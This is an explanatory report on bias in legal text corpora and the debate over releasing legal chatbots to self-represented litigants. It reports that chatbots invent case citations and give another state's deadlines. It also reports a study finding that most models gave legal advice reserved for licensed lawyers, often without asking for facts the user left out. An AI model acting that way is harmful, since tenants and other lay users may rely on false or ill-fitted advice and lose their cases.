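# Bias in legal text collections and the early release of automated legal help

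## How legal tools learn from text, and who uses them

Legal natural language processing, or legal NLP, is software that searches, classifies, summarises, predicts from or writes legal text. It learns from a corpus, a collection of texts that developers use to train, test or supply a language tool. In law, the corpus consists mainly of statutes, court decisions and official files. These texts leave out many disputes and preserve the mistakes and prejudices of the people who wrote them. People without lawyers now put legal questions directly to general-purpose chatbots, and courts receive papers that litigants have drafted with the chatbots' help. People disagree about whether the tools are ready for that use, and much of the disagreement is about how a text in the corpus affects a tool's answers.

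### The texts and the tasks

Statutes and regulations state general rules. Judgments apply those rules to one dispute and, in common-law countries such as the United States and England, also make law for later disputes. Courts select only some judgments for publication in official reports; an unpublished judgment may be held in a commercial database or only in the court's own file. A court filing, such as the complaint that opens a case or the answer to it, gives one side's account. Public bodies outside the courts produce administrative text, including case notes, benefit decisions and asylum files.

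Legal text is difficult for software to process. In *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain*, a survey of 131 studies, Ariai, Mackenzie and Demartini (2024) point to its specialised vocabulary, its constant cross-references to other legal texts and the many documents that exist only as PDFs a machine cannot easily read. A tool that paraphrases a clause can also change its legal effect, which may depend on a small detail. In a Canadian contract dispute of 2006, one comma in the English version of a termination clause seemed to allow early cancellation of a multimillion-dollar agreement, while the French version, without the comma, held the parties to five years.

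Four tasks are most relevant to this report. Search finds relevant statutes or cases. Question answering replies to a query in ordinary language. Judgment prediction forecasts a court's decision from a text describing the case. Drafting produces letters, contracts and court papers. Research effort has not matched public need. *The Law and NLP* (Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 171 papers and found that judgment prediction was the most common objective, at 20%, although it argues that such prediction does little for practising lawyers. A person with a legal problem is more likely to want an answer and then a document, often from the same chatbot in the same sitting.

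Suppose a tenant in an American city owes two months' rent. Her heating has been broken since November, and she has phoned the landlord several times but never written. She finds court papers taped to her door. She tells a chatbot that her landlord is kicking her out and that he never fixed the heat, so she shouldn't owe him anything, and asks what to do. She does not mention which state she lives in or the date on the papers. A useful reply depends on both, because they determine how long she has to respond, whether broken heating is a defence to unpaid rent, and whether phone calls count as notice of the defect.

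### Three routes from corpus to answer

A legal tool's answer draws on text that the model received in up to three ways: general pretraining, training on labelled examples, and retrieval when the user asks a question.

In pretraining, a developer has a model predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text, most of it not legal. After each wrong prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. Through this process the model learns a list of numbers for each word, called a word embedding, based on the words that appear near it. "Evict" gets numbers similar to those for "landlord" and "arrears" because writers use these words together. Modern models then refine each word's numbers according to the rest of the passage, so "notice" in a lease gets different numbers from "notice" in a newspaper.

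Pretraining does not label a sentence as good law or as the law of a particular state. A model may therefore learn a repealed rule repeated on thousands of web pages better than the amendment that replaced it. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, use the term temporal drift for the loss of accuracy when patterns from past data stop holding. Models pick up popular misconceptions from text in the same way, along with habitual associations between kinds of people and kinds of conduct. Pretraining also makes hallucinations possible. These are fluent statements by a model that are false or unsupported, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. Case citations follow a rigid format, so a model can invent a plausible one. A model might also confidently give the tenant another state's deadline.

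Training on labelled examples comes later and uses much less text. The developer supplies pairs of an input and the output the model should learn to give. Ariai and colleagues describe a German collection of 21,538 real questions from laypeople, each with a lawyer's answer based on specific paragraphs of the legal codes. They also describe a Swiss collection for judgment prediction, with more than 85,000 Federal Supreme Court cases in three languages. A model trained on the German pairs learns what a lawyer's reply to a layperson looks like, and one trained on the Swiss pairs learns which case descriptions tend to go with which outcomes.

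The people who label documents can introduce errors. Emory and Grossman give the example of junior lawyers who review batches of almost entirely irrelevant documents and mark some as relevant anyway, because finding nothing feels like not doing the job. Datasets for predicting judgments usually take the facts of a case from the court's own opinion, and Mahari and colleagues object that judges typically write that narrative with the outcome in mind. A judge about to rule against a tenant might record that she "gave no written notice of the defect" and leave out her phone calls. A model can then score well by picking up cues to the judge's decision, which doesn't help someone whose case is still undecided. One American dataset in Ariai and colleagues' survey avoids this problem because it is used to predict the outcome of class actions from the plaintiffs' complaints, though a complaint is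 also advocacy. Mahari and colleagues add that a model trained on published judgments may imitate the quirks of particular judges rather than the sound legal reasoning its makers wanted.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents when a user asks a question, and a model then writes an answer based on them. The system compares the question with a store of statutes, cases or web pages, either by matching words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and passes the closest passages to the model along with the question. Ariai and colleagues describe a system for French-language statutes in which a small model picks out the relevant provisions and a large one writes a long answer that cites them and lists the paragraphs it relied on. A reader can check such an answer against its sources, which is not possible when a model relies on pretraining alone.

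The search can still miss the right document. The tenant wrote "kicking me out", but Colorado's courts file eviction under "forcible entry and detainer", so a system that matches words would not connect the two. The right document may also be absent from the store, or the search may return one that is no longer law. Mahari and colleagues warn that researchers working on citation prediction have largely ignored whether a higher court has since overturned a case, so a tool may recommend overturned cases. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model may misstate it.

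A chatbot with web search can combine pretraining, training on labelled examples, and retrieval, and errors from each take different amounts of effort to fix. An operator can replace an outdated statute in a document store within minutes. Fixing bad labels requires relabelling the examples and training the model again. An error learned in pretraining is harder even to locate, and it can surface whenever retrieval returns nothing better.

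### Bias as error and bias as unfairness

"Bias" refers to several faults in this field. One is selection bias, the distortion that arises when the texts in a corpus differ systematically from the cases left out. Emory and Grossman give the example of a tool that learns to predict litigation outcomes from certain jurisdictions and then performs poorly in others, where precedents, procedure and judicial habits differ.

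Historical bias is prejudice or inequality in past decisions and wording that a corpus accurately records. If the judges of one county spent decades disbelieving tenants of one ethnic group, a model trained on a complete and accurate archive of their rulings would learn to predict that such tenants lose. Adding missing cases can correct selection bias, but here the added cases would show the same pattern. Ariai and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which biased predictions amplify the discrimination that produced them.

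Label bias arises when the outcome a model is trained to predict is a poor stand-in for what matters. (Emory and Grossman use "labeling bias" more narrowly, for mistakes by the people who apply the labels.) A developer who wants to estimate the strength of a tenant's defence might train a model on whether past tenants lost. Many of them lost by default judgment, a ruling against a party who never responded. Engstrom and Engstrom cite a default rate of 45% in Hawaii eviction cases from 2010 to 2016 in *The Making of the A2J Crisis*. A model trained to predict whether tenants lost would therefore largely be learning who failed to respond.

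Each of these can produce statistical bias, a systematic gap between a model's outputs and the reality they are supposed to match. Statistical bias is distinct from unfair treatment. For example, a tool that gives every user the same outdated deadline is statistically biased but doesn't treat anyone worse because of who they are. American discrimination law instead concerns decisions that intentionally disadvantage a protected group, or neutral-looking practices with discriminatory effects. Researchers can check for unequal treatment with a counterfactual test, in which they change one detail of a case, such as the defendant's sex, and see whether the output changes.

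Emory and Grossman hold that all discriminatory bias is also statistical bias, but that not all statistical bias is discriminatory. Historical bias makes the first claim hard to accept as it stands. A model that predicts exactly how a prejudiced court will rule is accurate when measured against the court's rulings and wrong only when measured against what the law required. Its prediction might help a tenant decide whether to settle, but it would be unjust for a legal aid office to use it to decide whether her case deserved a lawyer.

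### The people who ask

Tenants without lawyers are common in American courts. Engstrom and Engstrom report that roughly three-quarters of the 20 million or so civil cases that reach state courts each year have a side without a lawyer. People who represent themselves are called self-represented litigants, though American sources often use "pro se".

The often-repeated three-quarters figure is dated and covers only some civil cases. It comes from a National Center for State Courts study (2015) of 925,344 civil cases, excluding family matters, that closed in ten urban counties between July 2012 and June 2013. At least one party was self-represented in 76% of the cases. Plaintiffs had lawyers in 92% and defendants in 26%. The data also count nearly all defaulting defendants as unrepresented, so the 76% includes cases the defendant never contested as well as cases someone contested without a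 lawyer.

Recent figures from Colorado show the same imbalance. In the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026), 96% of responding parties in county civil cases had no lawyer, compared with 17% of those who filed. Most of these cases are debt collection, and the rest include evictions. The count is a snapshot from July 2026, so some of the unrepresented may hire a lawyer later. In family cases the two shares were nearly equal, at 74% and 76%, so the imbalance is specific to certain kinds of dispute. Nationally, landlord-tenant cases, which include evictions, remain the largest category of contract filings, according to preliminary figures in the National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*. *Pro Se Automation* reports that the self-represented share of non-prisoner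 filings in federal courts rose from a long-run level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025.

Legal aid, free or subsidised legal help for people who cannot afford a lawyer, reaches only part of this group. The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money to legal aid organisations across the United States, reports in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that these organisations turn away 49% of eligible applicants, or 1.8 million people a year, for lack of resources. Of the people they help, 29% get full representation and the rest get advice or brief services. According to the same document, low-income Americans get no or inadequate legal help for 92% of their civil legal problems. That figure comes from a 2021 survey of a probability-based panel, which Slosar (2022) reported in *The Justice Gap*.

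Eligibility for legal aid funded by the Legal Services Corporation ends at 125% of the federal poverty guidelines, or $41,250 a year for a family of four in 2026, according to the corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed*. Many people above that limit still cannot pay for a lawyer. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (2026) reports that middle-class people, who make up 52% of adults, would almost certainly not get a free lawyer and frequently face cases alone.

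The Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, surveyed about 17,700 people there in late 2023 about 34 kinds of legal issue. Two-thirds of adults had faced at least one in the previous four years, and almost a third of those did not get it adequately resolved, according to New Law Journal's *Legal needs not being met* (2024). That amounts to more than 22% of the population. This figure is only roughly comparable with the American 92%, because the American survey counts problems among people on low incomes, while the British one counts people at every income.

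Self-represented users also ask differently from lawyers. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, list buried facts, omissions and "folk-legal assumptions" among the features of lay users' prompts. They cite an experiment in which laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock court portal. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, rated the lay claims lower overall, with exceptions in both directions. The tenant's message, for example, omits the state and the date and assumes that no heat means no rent. A lawyer would ask her for the missing facts. The nearest equivalent in a model is abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer when it lacks the necessary facts or law.

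### Information and advice

Legal information is a general statement of the law, while legal advice is a recommendation about what a particular person should do. For example, "Tenants in this state must file an answer within a set number of days" is information, and "File your answer by Thursday and raise the broken heating as a defence" is advice. In many places, giving legal advice without a licence is the unauthorised practice of law.

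Researchers have not always distinguished legal information from legal advice. Ariai and colleagues write that legal question answering "aims to provide legal advice", but the systems they survey range widely. One project matches laypeople's likely questions to short pages that explain legal concepts in plain terms, which is clearly information. The German collection contains lawyers' replies to real people's problems, so a model trained on it learns something much closer to advice.

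Legal information is harder to separate from legal advice in a chatbot than in a leaflet. Every reader gets the same leaflet and must work out which paragraph applies. A chatbot uses a tenant's own account to select the rule for her, which is already a judgment about her case, even if every sentence in the reply is general. If she asks what she should do, a tool that gave only information would have to decline the question or answer a different one.

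## Three views on when legal tools should reach the public

Chatbots already give the kind of tailored legal advice that most American states reserve for licensed lawyers. Some reformers want the public to have this advice now, because most people who ask for it have no lawyer. Their critics want developers to withhold it until someone has shown that it is safe. Others would give the tools first to legal aid staff, court employees and advice charities, who could check an answer before anyone relied on it.

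### Release the tools now

Supporters of early release argue that a chatbot's answer should be compared with what people would do without it. Legal aid may turn a tenant away, and she may be unable to pay for a lawyer, so without the chatbot she would probably be on her own and might do nothing.

American holders of this view focus on the rules against unauthorised practice. *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), a policy paper from a consortium run by the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute, treats the state-by-state patchwork of practice rules as a significant barrier to tools for everyday legal problems. The center presents the paper as a call for state supreme courts and bar associations to lead the reform themselves. In *Scaling Justice*, Markovich and Ebron (2025) argue that uncertainty about the rules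 is enough to keep useful tools off the market. They accuse regulators of protecting lawyers' business model at consumers' expense, and they regard existing consumer protection and product liability law as a robust safeguard.

A two-part series from Thomson Reuters proposes that regulators police harm to the people who receive legal help, rather than who supplies it. It concedes that practice rules should still govern who may represent others in court. Thomson Reuters sells research software to lawyers and is a partner in the consortium, so it has a commercial interest in how the rules change.

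Several legal scholars hold versions of the same view. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) describe and dispute their positions in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. Joseph Avery and his co-authors accept the risk of an unlicensed tool because so many people cannot afford a lawyer. Ed Walters considers the practice rules outdated and anticompetitive and would not enforce them against software. Mia Bonardi and Karl Branting would exempt only certified tools, which is a large concession because somebody would then have to decide what a tool must get right before the public could use it.

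The reformers can also point to how states enforce the rules. Escher and colleagues cite work by Deborah Rhode and Lucy Ricca (2014), who found that lawyers file more complaints than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few cases of serious consumer injury in a year. This suggests that the rules partly protect lawyers from competition. It is weaker evidence that unlicensed advice is harmless, because a tenant who lost after following bad advice may never learn that the advice caused the loss.

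Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues are wary of releasing automated legal tools, but their 2024 paper *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* contains some of the best arguments for doing so. They write that refusing to use legal NLP could be a moral failure, like withholding a new medical treatment. They point out that people avoid lawyers partly because nobody can tell them at the outset what a case will cost, and that automation could make the price lower and more predictable. It could also bring legal help to places with few lawyers and narrow the gap between good and bad advice.

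David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, disputes the idea that technology will even out the contest between rich and poor litigants. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) takes its main examples from tools that large companies already use. Colossus, a program for pricing injury claims, has reportedly let car insurers settle for roughly 20% less than before. A set of tools built for Walmart drafts court papers and predicts how a case will end, so the company can settle with plaintiffs who have strong claims and fight those with weak ones. Engstrom accepts that some tools will help both sides, but expects the most powerful ones to stay with organisations that hold confidential settlement data.

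That prediction is plausible even now that chatbots are free. A chatbot can explain the law of damages to an injured driver, but it doesn't have the insurer's records of what it paid other people with the same injury. Personal injury attorneys who reviewed chatbot conversations for Escher and colleagues found that the chatbots sometimes recommended opening demands that were too low. But Engstrom's argument isn't a reason to keep chatbots from the driver, because the insurer would keep its software either way.

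### Who has to prove what

The wish to hold legal tools back predates chatbots. In 2019 a leading conference on language processing published a paper by Huajie Chen and colleagues on predicting prison terms. They trained a model on a large set of real Chinese criminal cases to predict the term for each charge and use these predictions to estimate the total. Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, asked whether the conference should have accepted the paper and who was entitled to decide.

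Leins and colleagues assessed the dataset from Chen's team using questions that other researchers had proposed for anyone who releases a dataset. Chen's team had removed defendants' first names but left surnames and places, which could identify someone from an ethnic minority or a thinly populated area. The team mentioned no ethical review and had not worked with legal authorities. The model learned from sentences that judges had imposed, but the dataset contained nothing about those judges. Studies in other countries have found demographic bias in judicial decisions. If a court later annulled a conviction, the dataset would still present the person as guilty.

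Much of the field's ethical debate at the time concerned dual use, when people use a system for something other than its intended purpose. OpenAI had just released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared people would use it for propaganda. Leins and colleagues thought the prison-term model raised a more basic problem, because even its intended use was troubling. Chen's team had suggested that judges could use it to check their colleagues' sentences. Leins and colleagues asked how much weight a judge should give such a prediction, and thought algorithms should arguably have no part in decisions about a person's freedom.

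They were much less sure who should enforce such a limit. They doubted that the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body, should act as ethical gatekeeper or had the resources to do so. They also acknowledged that major conferences had published work on similar datasets, and that OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse during its staged release. Their firmest proposal was that papers introducing a dataset should include a statement of what it contains and how its makers built it. They also raised the possibility of a structured risk assessment for every release of code or a model.

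Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021), in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, defended publication. Both had helped build an earlier model that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, a use that Leins and colleagues had judged closer to the social good. They mainly objected that Leins and colleagues had not weighed academic freedom. Some people value that freedom for its results, because a field with many lines of inquiry is more likely to reach the truth. Others hold that stopping a researcher's work wrongs the researcher even if the work is useless. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras argued that either position supports a presumption in favour of research, so anyone who wants to block a project should have to show a real probability of harm.

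They thought the critics had shown no such probability. They considered the chance that Chinese courts would adopt an academic model almost entirely theoretical. The court records were already public, so any danger to defendants came from the public database, not the researchers' copy of it.

Their second argument was that legal norms differ between countries. The privacy standard that Leins and colleagues applied resembles the law of the European Union and Australia, which is stricter than the law in much of the world. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras asked why a researcher in Singapore should have to meet it. Publishing judgments also has an old justification, which is that a state finds it harder to abuse punishments it must make public. France, by contrast, has made it a crime to analyse judges' decisions by algorithm, punishable by up to five years in prison. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras saw no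 reason to treat such a local rule as a standard for everyone.

Last, they warned against moralism, by which they meant judging research by moral standards more demanding than the law and a minimal duty not to harm others. They compared a research community that does this to a state that tells its citizens which ways of life are worthy. They thought a researcher's primary duty is to pursue the truth.

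Tsarapatsanis and Aletras conceded that academic freedom does not win "by default", that researchers in Europe and Australia must obey their own privacy law, and that they were not experts on China and might have misjudged the risk. The risk looks less remote now. By 2024 Valvoda and colleagues were writing that "automated judges already sentence people" in the United States and China, although the American systems they describe produce risk scores for a human judge to consult. The argument about public records is sounder but incomplete, because a dataset that researchers copy and reuse for years can keep a person's conviction in circulation after the original record has changed.

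Neither side was writing about products for the public, and academic freedom protects inquiry, so it doesn't entitle a company to offer eviction advice. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras's minimal duty not to harm others would even count against a chatbot that made a tenant miss her deadline. Only the question of who bears the burden of proof carries over from their argument to public tools. Reformers who want early release place that burden on whoever would restrict a tool, while those who want to hold tools back place it on the developer.

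### Which legal jobs to automate

Valvoda and colleagues argue that when a legal tool should reach the public depends on whose work it takes over. Most legal datasets consist of judgments, so many of the models trained on them are in effect models of judges. This is a serious matter in common-law countries, where a judge's decision can bind later courts. Judges also have to assess whether a witness is honest or a defendant acted with intent, which is hard to do from text alone. They must settle moral questions on which the public disagrees and explain their decisions to the public. Valvoda and colleagues also argue that models should not make law because training on past cases makes them backward-looking.

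Better models might overcome those obstacles, so Valvoda and colleagues add three objections that would apply even to a system as capable as a human judge. A government that replaced many judges with one system would concentrate power that is now spread among people who check one another. A mistake in that system could affect thousands of cases before anyone corrected it. The people who ran it would be harder to hold to account than a named judge and less exposed to the effects of its rulings.

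Valvoda and colleagues find lawyers easier to automate because a lawyer owes a duty to one client and does not make law. A lawyer's work can also be measured by whether it persuades judges and other lawyers. Because law firms compete and choose their own tools, a fault in one tool need not affect all of them. The researchers concede that one or two suppliers could still dominate.

That concession matters a great deal for laypeople. According to Escher and colleagues, the most popular chatbot apps in July 2026 came from three companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so one company's mistake about eviction deadlines could reach tenants across the country. A tool's ability to persuade a judge is also a poor measure of how well it meets many of the tenant's needs. She may do better to settle before the hearing, or to move out before a judgment goes on her record, and no judge would assess that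 advice.

Some of the technical objections are now out of date. Valvoda and colleagues wrote that legal models could not give reasons for their decisions. Current chatbots can write pages of reasons, though a fluent explanation need not reflect how the model reached its answer. Their practical conclusion still holds up well. Valvoda and colleagues consider it more realistic to assist lawyers and judges than to replace them, and would leave people to assess witnesses, make moral decisions and justify rulings.

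### Which questions a chatbot should answer

Many lawyers would let a chatbot help the public as long as it didn't give advice. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) held seven workshops with 20 legal experts in August 2023. Twelve were practising attorneys, and the rest were law teachers, students and a researcher. The experts worked from 33 realistic questions drawn from a legal advice forum on Reddit and from cases in practice. For each question they picked, they chose among seven kinds of reply, from a bare content warning to a recommended course of action, or wrote their own.

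Most of the experts preferred replies in the middle of the range, which gave relevant information or helped the user work through the question. Few chose to recommend actions, and none chose the content warning. In the experts' view, a chatbot may tell a user in Washington state that driving under the influence is illegal, but it should not tell a user who fell asleep in a parked car after drinking that this could count as the offence. Nor should it predict who will win or weigh the pros and cons of a choice.

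The experts disagreed more about how a chatbot should behave. Some opposed any use of chatbots for legal questions, while others wanted them to ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. Such questions would help the tenant, who left out her state and the date on her papers. But one participant objected that when a chatbot narrows down the facts and applies rules to them, it has already "become your lawyer". What a client tells a lawyer is also generally protected from disclosure, whereas an opponent with a court order may be able to obtain a chatbot conversation. Follow-up questions would make the chatbot's answer more accurate, but the user's replies could become evidence against them.

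These preferences deserve attention as professional judgment, but they don't measure what helps the public. The sample was small and mostly American, included no laypeople, and consisted of experts who were familiar with GPT-4-generation chatbots. Lawyers also have a financial interest in who may give advice. However, experts who used AI more often were more open to tailored answers, which suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the caution. In *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI*, Hagan (2024) asked community members how they would want to use such tools and what worried them, and argues that standards should not rest on experts' assertions about what people need.

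### The case against today's chatbots

Chatbots no longer behave as most of Cheong and colleagues' experts wanted, and Escher and colleagues measured how much they have changed. The researchers collected 65 court decisions about people accused of practising law without a licence, in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They turned each decision into a conversation in which a user describes the original client's situation and asks three times for the kind of help at issue in the case. In one, based on an Ohio foreclosure, the user asks which documents to file, then for help writing them, and then for other authorities to cite. The researchers ran these conversations on 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, and used another language model to classify the 26,910 replies.

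By that classification, 58.4% of the replies contained help that the law reserves for lawyers. The rate ranged from 20.3% for one of Meta's Llama models to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave such help more often. Company policy may be part of the reason. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped listing legal advice as a hazard in its constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, though the two models probably differ in other ways. Escher and colleagues object that AI companies have changed a limit that is for courts and bar authorities to set.

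The 58.4% figure measures how often the models gave advice when asked for it, not whether the advice was good. In the Ohio example, providing a template for a court document counted as a violation. A reformer could read the figure as a measure of how much help people now receive. The classification was also imperfect, since the model used for it agreed less closely with the two human annotators than they did with each other.

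Evidence about quality comes from four attorneys, who each reviewed ten conversations. They complained most about questions the chatbots failed to ask. After a car accident, for instance, some chatbots did not ask about neurological injuries, which laypeople tend to overlook when they have a broken bone. Homeowners who wanted to stop a foreclosure sale got suggestions such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure attorney would first have found out what the homeowner could afford and whether a delay would leave time to sell the house for more. That criticism applied to leading models of 2026. Much weaker models made some of the other errors. A small 2023 model, for example, advised submitting documents that do not exist.

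Forty conversations are enough to identify kinds of failure but too few to estimate how common they are. The attorneys also judged the replies by the standards of competent practice, so their reviews can't show whether a homeowner with no attorney would have done better alone. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that this is unclear but argue that "it is not enough to assert that these tools are better than nothing." They concede that specialised tools may suit some areas, such as clearing a criminal record, where the goal and the procedure are straightforward. They also report that the attorneys liked it when chatbots encouraged users to seek help and listed places to find it.

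### Start with trained helpers

A third approach would allow tools in legal services but keep a person between the model and the client. Its supporters mostly argue for building tools for professionals, and seldom for a rule delaying public access. Mahari and colleagues urge researchers to work on drafting, search, and systems that reuse an organisation's own past cases. A legal aid office with years of eviction files could use such a system to draft a tenant's answer from earlier answers, provided it kept clients' records private. Mahari and colleagues also support tools that explain legal language directly to laypeople.

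One expert in Cheong and colleagues' workshops favored tools for professionals because attorneys are liable for their advice whatever software they use, which makes misuse less likely. Others suggested that chatbots could conduct screening interviews and first calls. For example, a caseworker could then read a tenant's account, notice that the date on her papers was missing, and ask whether she had ever texted her landlord about the heating.

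Supervision also has a legal advantage. Hickey (2026), in *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law*, observes that access-to-justice organisations face more accusations of unauthorised practice where attorneys supervise less or software does more. But court staff can't offer all the help that lawyers can. Texas guidance, for instance, lets court staff explain how to file a small claim, but not whether a small claim or an ordinary civil action would be better. A tool that court staff used within those limits would leave the tenant's main question unanswered, whereas a legal aid lawyer could answer it.

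This approach gives up much of the reach that makes automation attractive. Legal aid organisations would have to serve almost twice as many people just to accept every eligible applicant, and many people with legal problems never apply. A purpose-built tool can be reserved for professionals, but withdrawing a general-purpose chatbot from people who already use it is impractical. Unless AI companies made their chatbots refuse legal questions again, giving tools to helpers first would add a safer service without replacing the existing one.

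Having a person check a legal tool's answers does not settle who is responsible for them. Valvoda and colleagues compare legal software to self-driving cars, where liability is least certain when the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over. A caseworker who approves forty machine-drafted answers in an afternoon would be in a similar position. Mahari and colleagues warn that poorly designed tools could embed bias and remove human oversight.

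### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk an adult may choose to take and whether the legal profession should control who gives advice. Evidence could settle much of the rest.

Early release is easier to defend if the written legal record resembles the disputes ordinary people have, so it matters which cases the record leaves out. It also matters how much prejudice and outdated law the surviving judgments and official files contain. These faults would justify holding a tool back only if they affected its answers, and training the model further or having it search current statutes might prevent that.

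Reformers who favour certification also need tests that predict how well a tool will serve a layperson. The researchers who built a Belgian dataset of lay legal questions included a warning about premature deployment in their own work. Whatever the tests show, whether a tool is better than no help depends on how often its answers are wrong in real use, whether someone like the tenant could tell, and what has happened to people who relied on those answers in actual cases.

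Starting with trained helpers makes sense only if they catch errors that clients would miss, instead of approving whatever the software produces. Field trials in legal aid offices have begun to provide evidence on how these helpers use the tools. The reformers' claim that existing law protects consumers depends on whether a person who loses a home after following a chatbot's advice can recover anything, and from whom.

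## Which cases the written record leaves out

Most legal disputes end without a judgment that a tool could learn from. People put up with a problem, settle it, or lose because they never responded, and judges decide many of the remaining cases without writing down their reasons. Courts publish only some of their written rulings, and databases miss some of what courts release. Researchers have mostly found that the missing cases differ from the recorded ones, so a collection of judgments probably doesn't give a fair picture of disputes in general. They know much more about the cases that drop out late, when a decision exists somewhere, than about those that drop out earlier.

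### Disputes that end without a ruling

The tenant's heating broke in November, but her problem reached a court only because her landlord sued for the rent. If she had kept paying despite the cold, the dispute would have left no legal text. Court records about broken heating therefore probably over-represent tenants who also owed rent. Researchers learn about problems that never reach court from surveys, like the one in England and Wales described earlier.

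If she ignores the papers on her door, she will lose by default, as tenants did in 45% of the Hawaii eviction cases mentioned earlier. The court file will then contain the landlord's complaint and a short judgment. A model trained on it would learn the landlord's version of events and the result, but nothing about the heating.

A lawsuit that settles usually leaves no public account of who was right. About two-thirds of American lawsuits settle, according to Klerman and Lee in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a review of research on which cases go to trial. Outside the United States, the share is often 20% or lower.

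George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the cases left after settlement are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes. Their model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct was above or below the legal standard, and the plaintiff wins if it was below. Both sides know the standard, but each has to estimate where the case lies and may get it wrong. Each side uses its estimate to work out the probability that the plaintiff will win.

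Because a trial costs more than a settlement, the two sides go to trial only if they disagree by enough to outweigh the saving:

P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

Here P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. J is the sum at stake, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, and S is their combined cost of settling. Suppose a former tenant sues for a $3,000 deposit, and a trial would cost the two sides $600 more than settling. They will go to trial only if their estimates differ by more than 600/3,000, or 20 percentage points.

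Klerman and Lee give figures that show which cases pass such a test. A plaintiff who thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard sees a 50% chance of winning. If the defendant's estimate of the case is one standard deviation less favourable to the plaintiff, the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. The estimates differ by 34 points, so the deposit case would go to trial. If the plaintiff instead thinks the case lies two standard deviations on the losing side, and the defendant's estimate is again one standard deviation worse, they put the plaintiff's chance at about 2% and 0.1%, and they settle. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but the disagreement hardly changes the odds when the plaintiff is almost certain to lose, or almost certain to win. Trials therefore consist largely of close cases.

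Priest and Klein became best known for predicting that, as both sides get better at forecasting outcomes, plaintiffs will win about half of the cases that go to trial, whatever the legal standard. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for this. Because only 1% of cases went to trial, Priest and Klein assumed that the other 99% settled, but judges dispose of many cases on motions before trial. Their more basic claim, that the cases that go to trial are unrepresentative, holds under nearly all later models of litigation, including ones that predict a different bias. For example, if defendants know more than plaintiffs about what happened, those at fault will tend to settle. The defendants who go to trial will then mostly have good defences, so plaintiffs will win a smaller share of trials than they would if every case were tried.

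Researchers can rarely test this because they seldom see the details of settlements. Klerman and Lee consider the best test to be a study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello, who had experts review the files of medical malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims that involved no error. A model trained on the trials would underestimate how often claims involved an error. Klerman's study of thirteenth-century private prosecutions found the opposite bias. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases the parties had already settled, and juries found 37% of defendants guilty in those cases, compared with 82% in cases that had not settled. In New York City injury cases, however, Klerman, Lee and a co-author found almost no difference between settlements and the expected value of trial awards.

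The bias varies with the kind of dispute, so a developer can't correct for settlement with one standard adjustment. Evictions may also fit Priest and Klein's theory badly, because it assumes that both sides know the legal standard, and the tenant thinks she owes no rent if she has no heat. She might reject a good offer because she misunderstands the law, or accept a bad one because she can't miss a day's work.

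### Rulings without a published opinion

A judge may decide a case by announcing the result aloud or signing a one-page order. Reinert (2019) observes in *Measuring Selection Bias in Publicly Available Judicial Opinions* that often only the parties know what the court did. Reinert studied how federal trial judges ruled on motions to dismiss, in which a defendant argues that the complaint would fail even if everything in it were true. He found that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, over-represented certain districts, kinds of decision and types of case.

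The cases a source leaves out can change what a researcher concludes about how courts behave. For litigation involving the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020), in *Mapping the Iceberg*, compared published opinions, everything available on Westlaw or Lexis, and the fuller records in PACER, the federal courts' electronic docket system. The number of visible cases and motions varied greatly between these sources. The choice of source could also affect findings about how often litigants succeed and whether judges appointed by presidents of different parties behave differently. A tool that predicts judgments estimates much the same things, so two developers who used different sources for the same courts could get different odds.

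Written decisions are more common on appeal, but federal judges resolved more than 87% of appeals through unpublished opinions over a recent five-year period, according to *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (Brown, Ford and colleagues, 2022). These opinions typically give abbreviated reasons and do not bind later courts. Despite the name, many are available online, and lawyers may cite those issued since 2007 in any federal appeals court.

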